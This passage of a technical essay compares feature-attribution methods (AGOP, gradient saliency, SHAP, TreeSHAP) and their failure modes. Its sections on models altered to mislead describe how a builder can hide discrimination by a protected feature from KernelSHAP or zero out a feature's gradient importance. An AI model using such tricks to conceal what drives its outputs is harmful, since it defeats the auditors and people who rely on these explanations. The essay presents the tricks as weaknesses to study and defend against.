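The AGOP also has an advantage over all three noise-based methods because it uses real data points, so it needs no artificial noise or choice of noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad evaluates some gradients outside the range of valid inputs, and estimates that the resulting noise can make up over 12% of a map.

### What the average discards

The AGOP contains no information about the overall sign, because f and −f have the same matrix. Reporting the mean slope ḡ_j next to the diagonal entry M_jj restores the sign if the effect has a consistent direction. The ratio ḡ_j²/M_jj measures this consistency, and is 1 when the slope is the same everywhere and 0 when positive and negative slopes cancel.

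Averaging also hides features that matter for only a few inputs, as in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' construction. Suppose feature A has a slope of 1 for one input in 100 and no effect otherwise, while feature B has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. Their diagonal entries in the AGOP are 0.01 and 0.04, so B ranks first, although A matters five times as much for the inputs it affects. Squaring the slopes reduces the problem, since B would lead by a factor of 20 instead of 4 with mean absolute slopes.

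An object that moves around between images has the same effect, because each pixel matters in only a few of them. Katakam found that the diagonal becomes diffuse. He proposes multiplying the saliency at one input by √(M_jj / max M_kk), which keeps the explanation specific to that input but gives more weight to features with large average slopes. This can go wrong for rare features. If A mattered for one input in 10,000, its weight would be 0.05 against 1 for B. At that input, A's slope is 1 and B's is 0.2, but the weighted scores would be 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B.

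### Saturated outputs

An output is saturated when a feature has a strong effect overall but a small slope at the current input. A classifier's probabilities saturate when it is confident, so an AGOP computed from them mostly describes the model near its decision boundary.

In a two-class model, let p be the probability of the true class. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two raw class scores, or logits. As before, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds. For the usual training loss, −ln p, the factor has magnitude 1 − p. The table shows how much a point counts after these factors are squared, given the same slope in the log-odds.

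| Probability of the true class | AGOP of the log-odds | AGOP of the loss | AGOP of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The AGOP of the loss mostly describes points that the model gets badly wrong.

Computing the AGOP on probabilities instead of log-odds can reverse a ranking. For example, a loan model might give 99% of customers a probability of 0.99, with a log-odds slope of 1 in income and 0 in age. The other 1% have a probability of 0.5, with a log-odds slope of 1 in age and 0 in income. The AGOP of the log-odds ranks income first by a factor of 99, while the AGOP of the probability ranks age first by a factor of about 6. More data wouldn't change either result. Small changes in age do move the probabilities more in mean square, but that is a poor explanation of why most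 customers have a high probability.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds the same problem when tracing a language model's predictions to its training data. It takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and the loss gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, which shrinks as the model grows confident. The paper replaces the loss with the log-odds of the correct answer, whose gradient with respect to the logits doesn't vanish. The same algebra applies to input gradients because the step from logits to loss is the same.

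### Different logits, same predictions

Raw logits avoid saturation, but as mentioned earlier, adding the same term to all of them changes the AGOP without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this term can be any function h(x), so the added gradient ∇h(x) can be anything.

Consider a two-class model with logits x_1 and −x_1. Its predictions depend only on x_1.

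| Function added to both logits | Logits | AGOP diagonal of the first logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x_1 and −x_1 | (1, 0) |
| 10x_2 | x_1 + 10x_2 and −x_1 + 10x_2 | (1, 100) |
| −x_1 | 0 and −2x_1 | (0, 0) |

All three models make identical predictions on every input. The second diagonal ranks an irrelevant feature first, and the third gives no weight to the only feature that matters. Averaging over more data doesn't help because the added gradient is the same at every point.

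Ordinary training probably doesn't produce shifts this extreme. The derivatives of the training loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weight vectors across classes. Any shift comes from the random starting weights, and weight decay shrinks it. But if someone had added a large shift, no one could detect it from the predictions.

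Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of real networks look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with a penalty that improves this implicit model. The gradients became more informative, although accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, and making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, the AGOP of a logit may partly reflect which pixels are typical of a class rather than which pixels distinguish it from other classes.

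The log-odds of one class against all the others avoid both problems. They depend only on the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them, and they don't flatten out as the model becomes confident. They seem a better default than probabilities for explaining confident predictions. But a change in probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 changes the log-odds a lot, although it rarely affects a decision. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient-based methods vary significantly between logits and probabilities.

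### Features that matter in other images

Gradients can also highlight parts of an input that played no role in its prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a dataset to show this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information about the label. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

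Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the gradients highlighted both the digit block and the pattern block. When the researchers put the digit on top in every image and trained new networks, the gradients highlighted only the top block. They call this feature leakage, because features that matter in other images leak into the explanation of this one.

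Even for a linear function, the gradient can be non-zero for features that contribute nothing to the output at a given input. Suppose exactly one of x_1 to x_5 is +1 or −1 in each input, the others are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero feature. The function f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 in all five features, even at an input where only x_1 is non-zero. At that input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to x_1.

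A linear model must behave this way, but Shah and colleagues prove that a more flexible model can too. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a solution that separates the classes with the largest possible margin. Its gradient is equally large in every block that ever contains the signal and zero in the other blocks.

That gradient would be a bad explanation of a single prediction, but it gives a good AGOP. The diagonal has the same value for every feature that matters somewhere in the data and is zero for the rest, which is the correct global answer. The leak becomes a problem again if one averages a single trained model's gradients over a subgroup of inputs. For example, the AGOP over only the images with the digit on top would still highlight the bottom block. Training a separate model for each group, as xRFM does, avoids this if the same features matter throughout each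 group.

Adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small input changes chosen to cause errors, largely removed the leak in these experiments. On photographs, the gradients of adversarially trained networks also identified useful pixels much better than those of standard networks. Saliency may therefore be more trustworthy for some models than for others with similar accuracy.

### Models altered to mislead

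Srinivas and Fleuret's shift can also be used to deceive. They note that experiments by Heo and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that one can alter a model to give arbitrary explanations without affecting its performance.

Switching to probabilities or log-odds prevents the logit shift but not every manipulation. Suppose a lender's score depends on a postcode-based index x_1 between 0 and 1. If the lender rounds x_1 to two decimal places inside the model, the index changes by at most 0.005 and the predictions hardly change. But the slope in x_1 is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the AGOP entry for x_1 is zero for practically any dataset. Permutation importance would stay about the same, since it shuffles whole values. Difference quotients over steps much longer than 0.01 would also detect the score's dependence on x_1.

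Averaging protects against attacks on single inputs. Several researchers have altered an image slightly and transformed the image's saliency map without changing the prediction. The AGOP averages over n data points, so if no gradient is longer than R, altering one point can change a diagonal entry by at most R²/n.

### Randomisation tests

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that a simple edge detector produces similar pictures, and they propose two tests.

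The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The second test trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. If the maps explain what the model has learned, they should change substantially in both tests.

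Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but their absolute values still showed the outline of the object. The outline probably remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which stays visible whatever the gradients are.

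Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail these checks because of the dataset. In standard datasets, they say, the object fills the image, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. They designed tasks that avoid this overlap. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the network had to identify either the digit or the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its map differed clearly from the one for a random network.

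Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further criticisms:

- Noise gets the best scores. Two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity, so a method that produced pure noise would pass. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.
- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers ignore a pixel, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give it a low score both before and after.

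In a different test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, reversing their order in the randomisation test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises a related concern that random weights may make the network itself less smooth and its gradients noisier.

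Researchers still use randomisation tests, but usually alongside other tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls them a complementary diagnostic. In that paper, randomising the last three layers of an image network changed plain saliency a lot but left the pixel ranking from a method called SplitLRP almost the same. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, also compares each map with the input to check whether the map merely copies the data. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one randomisation test and separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

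A saliency map can pass a randomisation test, which checks that it depends on the trained weights, and still tell a reader little about where the object is. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten layers in networks that recognise pets, and the explanations changed moderately to strongly. On the same dataset, however, only 32% to 37% of the pixels that saliency ranked highest were on the animal, compared with about 30% expected for random pixels. This doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful, because the networks may have used the background.

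### What the tests would show for the AGOP

Katakam compares AGOP-based maps with other methods in several ways, but not with a randomisation test. In theory, the AGOP for a single input should pass this test, because it ranks pixels in the same order as gradient saliency, which passes. For a whole dataset, the result probably depends on which layers the test randomises.

As described earlier, the AGOP of many trained networks is nearly proportional to the first layer's Gram matrix, WᵀW, and the same holds on average for very wide networks with random later layers and Gaussian inputs. Randomising every layer except the first might therefore leave the ranking nearly unchanged, which a tester would record as a failure. Binder and colleagues' second criticism would apply here, because the first layer still determines which features the network can respond to.

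Randomising the first layer as well gives a more useful test. With enough hidden units, WᵀW is then close to a multiple of the identity, so all features get similar scores and their order is random. In a convolutional network, central pixels tend to score higher even before training, because a 3 × 3 filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions but a corner pixel from only four. If an AGOP map is brightest in the centre, readers should compare it with the map of a random network before attributing the pattern to training.

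*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a formal hypothesis test, in which a finding counts only if it is stronger than those the same method produces on randomised networks. For the AGOP diagonal, one could train several networks on shuffled labels and check whether a feature's share of the diagonal is larger with the true labels. Shares are better than raw entries here because memorising random labels tends to make a network steep in every direction. The paper calls removing such false findings a low bar, and argues that explanations should also predict the effects of intervening on the model.

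## Where do Shapley explanations mislead?

Shapley values avoid some of the weaknesses of gradients because they compare the model's outputs at inputs that can be far apart. A saturated output or a rounded input therefore doesn't hide a feature's effect. But Shapley values depend on how a feature's absence is defined, and several of the main objections to SHAP come from that choice. Others arise when people use Shapley values to answer questions that the values don't address.

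### Three ways to remove a feature

The model's output given only the features in S, written v(S), has three common definitions. All three keep those features at their values in the input x.

- **Baseline:** the other features take their values from one fixed reference input x′.
- **Marginal, or interventional:** the other features take their values from randomly drawn rows of the data, whatever the values in S are, and v(S) is the average output.
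- **Conditional, or observational:** v(S) is the average output over the rows that match x on the features in S, that is, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal Shapley value averages the baseline Shapley values obtained by using each data row as the baseline. The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. When features are dependent, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores, because that feature helps predict others that the model uses. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) notes that the marginal version is more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from.

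The choice of baseline can change the sign of a Shapley value. Suppose f(x) = x², x is standard normal, and we want to explain the output at x = 0.5. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley value is 0.25. The marginal Shapley value is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, because the average output is 1. Both are correct, since the output is higher than at x = 0 but lower than average.

### What the axioms guarantee

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three axioms. Symmetry requires that features that always add the same amount to v get equal credit. The dummy axiom requires that a feature that never adds anything gets no credit. Additivity requires that a feature's credit in the sum of two games equals the sum of its credits in each game. Once v is fixed, only the Shapley rule divides the total in a way that satisfies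 all three axioms.

These axioms apply directly to the value function v and only indirectly to the model. A feature the model ignores is a dummy in the marginal game but may not be in the conditional game.

Additivity is the least obvious Shapley axiom, and Kumar and colleagues show what happens without it. A rule that gives dummy features nothing and splits the total equally among all the others satisfies symmetry and the dummy axiom. For the linear model 3x_1 − 2x_2 + 0.5x_3, this rule would give all three features the same credit at almost every input. Additivity excludes this rule, which is why Shapley values are sensible for additive models.

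Shapley values are less informative about the effect of changing a feature when features interact, because the Shapley rule splits an interaction equally among the features involved. For f = x_1x_2x_3 with independent features centred at zero, each feature gets a third of the output at (10, 1, 0.1). The gradient there is (0.1, 1, 10), so a small change in x_3 has 100 times the effect of an equal change in x_1.

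### Exact values and estimates

Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features requires covering all 2^d subsets, which is over a billion for 30 features. Fast exact methods exist only for some kinds of model, notably decision trees, so most published SHAP values are estimates.

KernelSHAP works for any model, because its weighted linear regression needs only the values of v for a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations, but Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP draws the missing features without regard to the ones that are present, so it estimates the marginal version. The two versions are equal only when the features are independent. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, there is no known bound on how far KernelSHAP's estimates can be from the exact values.

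DeepSHAP, which is for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline and passes credit for the difference back through the layers. The rule is exact for simple components such as a single linear layer, but chaining them gives only an approximation for the whole network. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, which can't happen with exact Shapley values.

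GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. With more samples, it approaches the average of Integrated Gradients over those baselines. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, note that Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value if the function is the sum of a multilinear function, such as x_1x_2, and a smooth additive function. For other functions, more samples don't remove any difference between GradientSHAP and the Shapley value. In the earlier example min(x_1, x_2), GradientSHAP would give all the credit to x_1, as Integrated Gradients does, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature.

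So when a SHAP chart and an AGOP ranking disagree, the estimator may be the reason. Researchers who compare the two should report which estimator and baseline data they used.

### Do the values answer practical questions?

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the conditional and marginal versions as a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, and adding a redundant feature changes the scores of the others. The marginal version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Suppose a dataset contains x_1, x_2 and their product x_3 = x_1x_2. To compute v for the first two features, KernelSHAP combines x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 3 with values of x_3 from other rows, perhaps −1. The training data contain no such input, but the model's output on it affects the explanation.

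Both the marginal and conditional versions have defenders. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit features that the model ignores. They recommend the marginal version with an explicit reference group, so that the scores explain why the output is f(x) rather than f(r) for a reference input r. Frye and colleagues keep the conditional version but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores then depend heavily on how much we know about the causes.

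The AGOP has a weaker form of this problem. It uses gradients at real inputs, so it doesn't need hybrid rows. But the partial derivative with respect to x_3 describes changing x_3 while holding x_1 and x_2 fixed, which also breaks the rule x_3 = x_1x_2.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values are a poor guide to action. In their example, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x is standard normal. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, against an average of 0, so the Shapley value is +2. The person might conclude that raising x further would help, but the score is already at its maximum. The gradient at x = 1 is zero, so no small change in x will help. The AGOP entry is 8, but it measures the score's sensitivity to x across the population, so it doesn't help this person decide whether to change x.

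Finally, they cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP charts and trusted them too much. I see no reason to expect data scientists to do better with AGOP charts, which look much the same.

Hama and colleagues respond to these criticisms by arguing that opaque models are widely used anyway, so methods that can reveal their flaws are still worth having.

### Classifiers in which irrelevant features score highest

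Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, judge Shapley values by a logical standard of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take.

One of their classifiers has three binary features. It predicts class 1 whenever x_1 = 1. Otherwise it predicts class 3 if x_3 = 1, class 2 if only x_2 = 1, and class 0 if both are zero. At the input (1, 0, 0), only x_1 is relevant, but the Shapley values of x_1, x_2 and x_3 are −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24, so x_1 has the smallest score in absolute value.

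This example depends on treating class labels as quantities. If we explain whether the model predicts class 1, the function is just x_1 and the Shapley values are ½, 0 and 0. But that reply doesn't work for models whose outputs are real quantities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a regression tree with two binary features:

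| | x_2 = 0 | x_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x_1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x_1 alone is enough to determine that the output is 1. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of x_1 is 0 and that of x_2 is 0.25. Learning x_1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x_2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes average to 0.

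The reply also doesn't help with two-class models, whose output is 0 or 1. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist for every even number of binary features from four upwards. Huang and Marques-Silva also found that in two published decision trees, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 19.7% of the inputs to one tree and about 17% for the other. In classifiers they built from five public datasets, the rate was between 11.5% and 33.3%.

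The natural defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this and reply that a feature with no role in keeping or changing a prediction can't be important in any ordinary sense. They are right that a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean a feature has no influence. But "refutation" seems too strong, because the values still divide the gap between the prediction and the average output exactly as the formula specifies.

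Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley rule but applying it to a different game, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, this gives x_1 a score of 1 and x_2 a score of 0. They compared the new scores with SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that is 1 when the top features are identical. They report essentially no correlation, although the average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower data.

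The new game's scores also don't reflect the size of an effect. For f = 3x_1 + 0.01x_2 with both features between 0 and 1, only fixing both guarantees the exact output, so each feature scores ½. If we allow the output to change by up to 0.01, the scores become 1 and 0.

A tree has no useful gradient, but the smooth function −½ + 1.5x_1 + 2x_2 − 2x_1x_2 has the same four outputs. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.5, 0), which correctly singles out x_1. The AGOP diagonal, averaged over the four inputs, is (1.25, 2), which ranks x_2 first. This is because the AGOP measures importance over all four inputs, where x_2 does have the larger effect, rather than at (1, 1). The mean absolute SHAP values, 0.25 and 0.5, give the same global ranking.

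### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a limit on all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

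The task is to infer from a feature's attribution at x how the model behaves when that feature changes by up to δ, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem assumes that some baseline data lie outside this range and that the model class can combine any behaviour near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks generally can. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attributions beats random guessing in the worst case.

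A feature's Shapley value doesn't determine how the model responds to small changes in that feature, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose the feature x is uniform between −1 and 1, and we explain the output at x = 0. By completeness, the Shapley value of x is f(0) minus the average output. This is 0 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, although raising x has opposite effects in the two models. The average also depends on inputs far from 0, so changing the model only there can give x any Shapley value at 0.

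The theorem doesn't rule out success on simple models, such as linear ones, and it doesn't apply to dividing a prediction's gap from the average among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks avoid the worst case, using five tabular and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

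The theorem doesn't apply to the AGOP, because the AGOP's diagonal isn't complete. For f = x, the diagonal entry is 1 at every input, while f(x) minus its average changes with x. The diagonal does meet the linearity condition, because in a sum of one-feature functions the slope in x_j depends only on feature j's own function.

The AGOP is no better at these tasks. It discards the overall sign of the gradient, so it can't distinguish a rising output from a falling one. It also averages over the data, so it can't measure sensitivity at a particular input. For example, a model with a slope of 1 everywhere has the same diagonal entry as one with a slope of 0 for half of the data and √2 for the rest.

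An EGOP entry of zero is more informative than a SHAP value of zero, though. If the model is continuously differentiable and the inputs have positive density around x, a zero entry implies that the model is flat in that feature near x. The SHAP value of f = x at x = 0 is also zero, but that model isn't flat anywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient at x detects sensitivity to small enough changes. Their proposition uses one threshold for a whole class of models, which requires some limit on how fast slopes can change. For example, the function kx² has zero slope at 0 for every k, but a large k makes its output change a lot within any fixed distance. More generally, they advise defining the task and querying the model directly. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, with no false alarms and a detection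 rate above 90%.

A separate theorem probably does apply to the AGOP. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features.

### Models that hide what they use

KernelSHAP's use of impossible inputs also lets a model's builder hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that first check whether an input looks real. On real inputs they discriminate by a protected feature such as race, and on artificial ones they use a harmless feature. KernelSHAP evaluates the classifier mostly on artificial inputs, so its explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

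One defence is to switch to conditional Shapley values, which use realistic replacement values, but these sometimes credit features that the model ignores. Researchers are still developing other defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

This trick doesn't work on the AGOP, because computing it never involves evaluating the model on hybrid rows. But the AGOP might still miss the discrimination, since a rule whose output jumps between the two values of a yes-or-no feature has zero slope at every real input, like the rounded postcode index described earlier.

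### Why a small average doesn't make a feature safe to drop

Researchers often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that even an average of exactly zero doesn't justify discarding a feature. They used a linear program to construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on both features, although the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point.

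A smaller example works in the same way. Let x_1 be 0 for half of the data, 1 for a quarter and −1 for a quarter, and let x_2 = x_1². The model is

f = x_1(4x_2 − 3)

The output equals x_1 on every row, and x_2 doesn't reveal the sign of x_1, so dropping x_1 would badly hurt prediction. Yet the marginal SHAP value of x_1 is zero at all three points. Take the point (1, 1). The average output is 0. With x_1 = 1 and x_2 drawn at random, the output is 1 or −3, with an average of −1. With x_2 = 1 and x_1 drawn at random, the average is 0. The value for x_1 is therefore ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0, and x_2 gets all the credit. The −3 is the model's output at x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, a combination that never occurs, and it exactly cancels the credit x_1 would otherwise get.

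Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The average then includes the combinations that were missing. In the example, the average for x_1 rises from 0 to ½, the same as for x_2.

They prove that if the output lies between 0 and 1 and the shuffled average for a feature is at most ε, some function without that feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its estimates are far from the exact values. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With 100 features, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires an average of at most one millionth. The error is also averaged over the shuffled data, so it could be much larger on the real rows if these are rare among the shuffled ones.

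In the example, the AGOP diagonal is 5 for x_1 and 8 for x_2, so x_1 gets a nonzero score, although it still ranks below x_2. But the AGOP can fail in the same way on other data. One example is a function on a ring with an inner radius of 1. When x_2 is between −1 and 1, the function equals (1 − x_2²)² on the right-hand side of the ring and −(1 − x_2²)² on the left, and it is zero otherwise. Its slope in x_1 is zero at every point on the ring, so the AGOP entry for x_1 is zero, even though the sign of the output depends on x_1. The output changes across the hole in the ring, where there is no data and no slope is measured. Gaps in the data cause the same problem for the Poincaré inequality.

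### Ordering features for insertion and deletion tests

Researchers often compare feature rankings with insertion and deletion tests. Hama and colleagues' insertion test starts at an input x and switches its features one by one to their values in another input x′, beginning with those that should raise the output most. A ranking scores better if the outputs along the way have a larger sum. A deletion test begins with the features that should lower the output most, and a ranking scores better if the output falls early.

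Hama and colleagues show that ranking features by Shapley value does not always give the best order. One example of their construction is f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 − 1.5x_1x_2, with the input moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The Shapley values are 2.25 for x_1, 1.25 for x_2 and 1 for x_3.

| Order of switching | Outputs after each switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_3 (Shapley order) | 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
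| x_1, x_3, x_2 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |

After x_1 has switched, x_2 adds only 0.5, while x_3 adds 1. x_2 still has a higher Shapley value than x_3 because the Shapley value also includes the orders in which x_2 switches before x_1 and adds 2.

This can't happen with only two features, or when the model is an increasing function of a sum of one-feature functions, as in logistic regression. Hama and colleagues regard neither measure as wrong, because the two weight interactions differently. In their tests on house prices and particle-physics data, KernelSHAP gave the best rankings overall among six methods, and Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster.

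The AGOP has the same problem in this example. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its diagonal is (5.25, 1.75, 1), which gives the same inferior order. The AGOP can also give a worse order where the Shapley order is optimal. In a logistic regression, the best order depends on each coefficient times the signed change in its feature. The AGOP diagonal contains only the squared coefficients, up to a common factor, so it would put a feature with a large coefficient first even if that feature barely changed or lowered the output. A low AGOP score on an insertion test may therefore mean only that a global ranking is a poor substitute for a local one.

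## How does the AGOP compare with importance scores from decision trees?

Impurity importance is calculated from a tree's splits, while the AGOP is calculated from a model's gradients. Comparing the two is awkward because a smooth model has no splits, and a standard tree predicts a constant value within each leaf, so its gradient there is zero.

### A worked split

Suppose a tree predicts a risk score from two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common. The average score is then 20 and the variance is 1,200.

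The tree splits on fever first. Patients without fever all score 0, so their variance is 0. Patients with fever score 0 or 80, which gives a variance of 1,600. They make up half the data, so a variance of 800 remains and the impurity importance of fever is 400. The tree then splits the fever group on cough, which removes the remaining 800, so the importance of cough is 800.

Cough scores twice as high as fever even though the two symptoms play identical roles. A tree that split on cough first would make the same predictions, but the scores would be reversed. In the ANOVA decomposition, each symptom alone contributes a variance of 400, and so does their interaction. Impurity importance assigns the whole interaction to the feature that the tree splits on later. It therefore depends on the particular tree, whereas the AGOP depends only on the function and the inputs.

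### A feature that gains influence and loses importance

Lundberg and Lee used a pair of trees like this to criticise impurity importance. The second tree predicts 10 points more than the first for any patient with a cough, and the same as the first for everyone else. Cough now has more influence, so the tree splits on it first. The last two rows of the table explain the prediction for a patient with both symptoms.

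| Score | Cough, first tree | Cough, second tree | Fever, first tree | Fever, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Change in average output along the patient's path | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The impurity importance of cough falls from 800 to 625 because the interaction is now credited to fever. The path method, which XGBoost used at the time to explain single predictions, has the same problem. The SHAP value of cough rises, as it should, because the Shapley rule averages over both orders in which the features can be added, regardless of the order of the splits.

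Lundberg and Lee therefore developed TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for trees. To find the expected output when only some features are known, it passes the patient's data down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the patient's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of the training data in each. Repeating this for every subset of features would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP handles all the subsets together by tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that reach each leaf. For T trees, each with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, the time is proportional to TLD².

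These weights make TreeSHAP depend on the structure of the tree too. If only cough is known, a tree that splits on fever first uses the share of all patients who have fever, while one that splits on cough first uses the share among patients with the same cough status. The two shares are equal here because the symptoms are independent. If the symptoms were correlated, two trees with identical predictions could get different SHAP values.

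### Rounding errors and rankings in TreeGrad

A later algorithm, Linear TreeShap, reduced the time per tree to be proportional to LD. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that its results can be badly wrong for deep trees. Linear TreeShap stores polynomials as their values at a set of points and has to invert a matrix to use them. The inversion can magnify rounding errors more when the matrix's condition number is larger, and this number grows exponentially with depth, exceeding 100,000 at a depth of 20.

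To measure the errors, they trained trees on a dataset with 11 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values from all 2,048 subsets. For trees dozens of levels deep, Linear TreeShap's error was up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. This should matter little for boosted trees, which are often shallow (those in Lundberg and Lee's experiment had at most six levels), but random forests usually have much deeper trees.

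TreeGrad-Shap doesn't need the matrix. Suppose each feature is known with probability t. The derivative of the expected output with respect to feature j's probability of being known is a polynomial in t. Its average over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value of feature j. For cough in the first tree, the derivative is 20(1 + t), which averages to 30, as in the table. A standard integration rule computes this average exactly from the derivative at about D/2 values of t. The "gradients" in the algorithm's name are slopes with respect to the probability of knowing a feature, while the AGOP uses slopes with respect to the feature's value.

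Li, Yu and Low also study insertion and deletion tests, and argue that doing well on both is closely related to finding a set of features for which the model's output is high when only those features are known and low when only the others are. They prove that, for models with more than three features, every linear attribution method, including the Shapley value, has at least one pair of feature sets that its scores can't reliably compare. The pair can differ between methods.

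Their ranking method searches for the best set directly. It starts with every feature known with probability ½, adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent, and scores each feature by its average gradient during the ascent. On decision trees trained on nine datasets, it clearly outperformed the Shapley value and its variants on insertion and was competitive on deletion. These results are weak evidence that the new scores are more faithful, because the method optimises almost the same quantity that the tests measure.

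### Noise features with high scores

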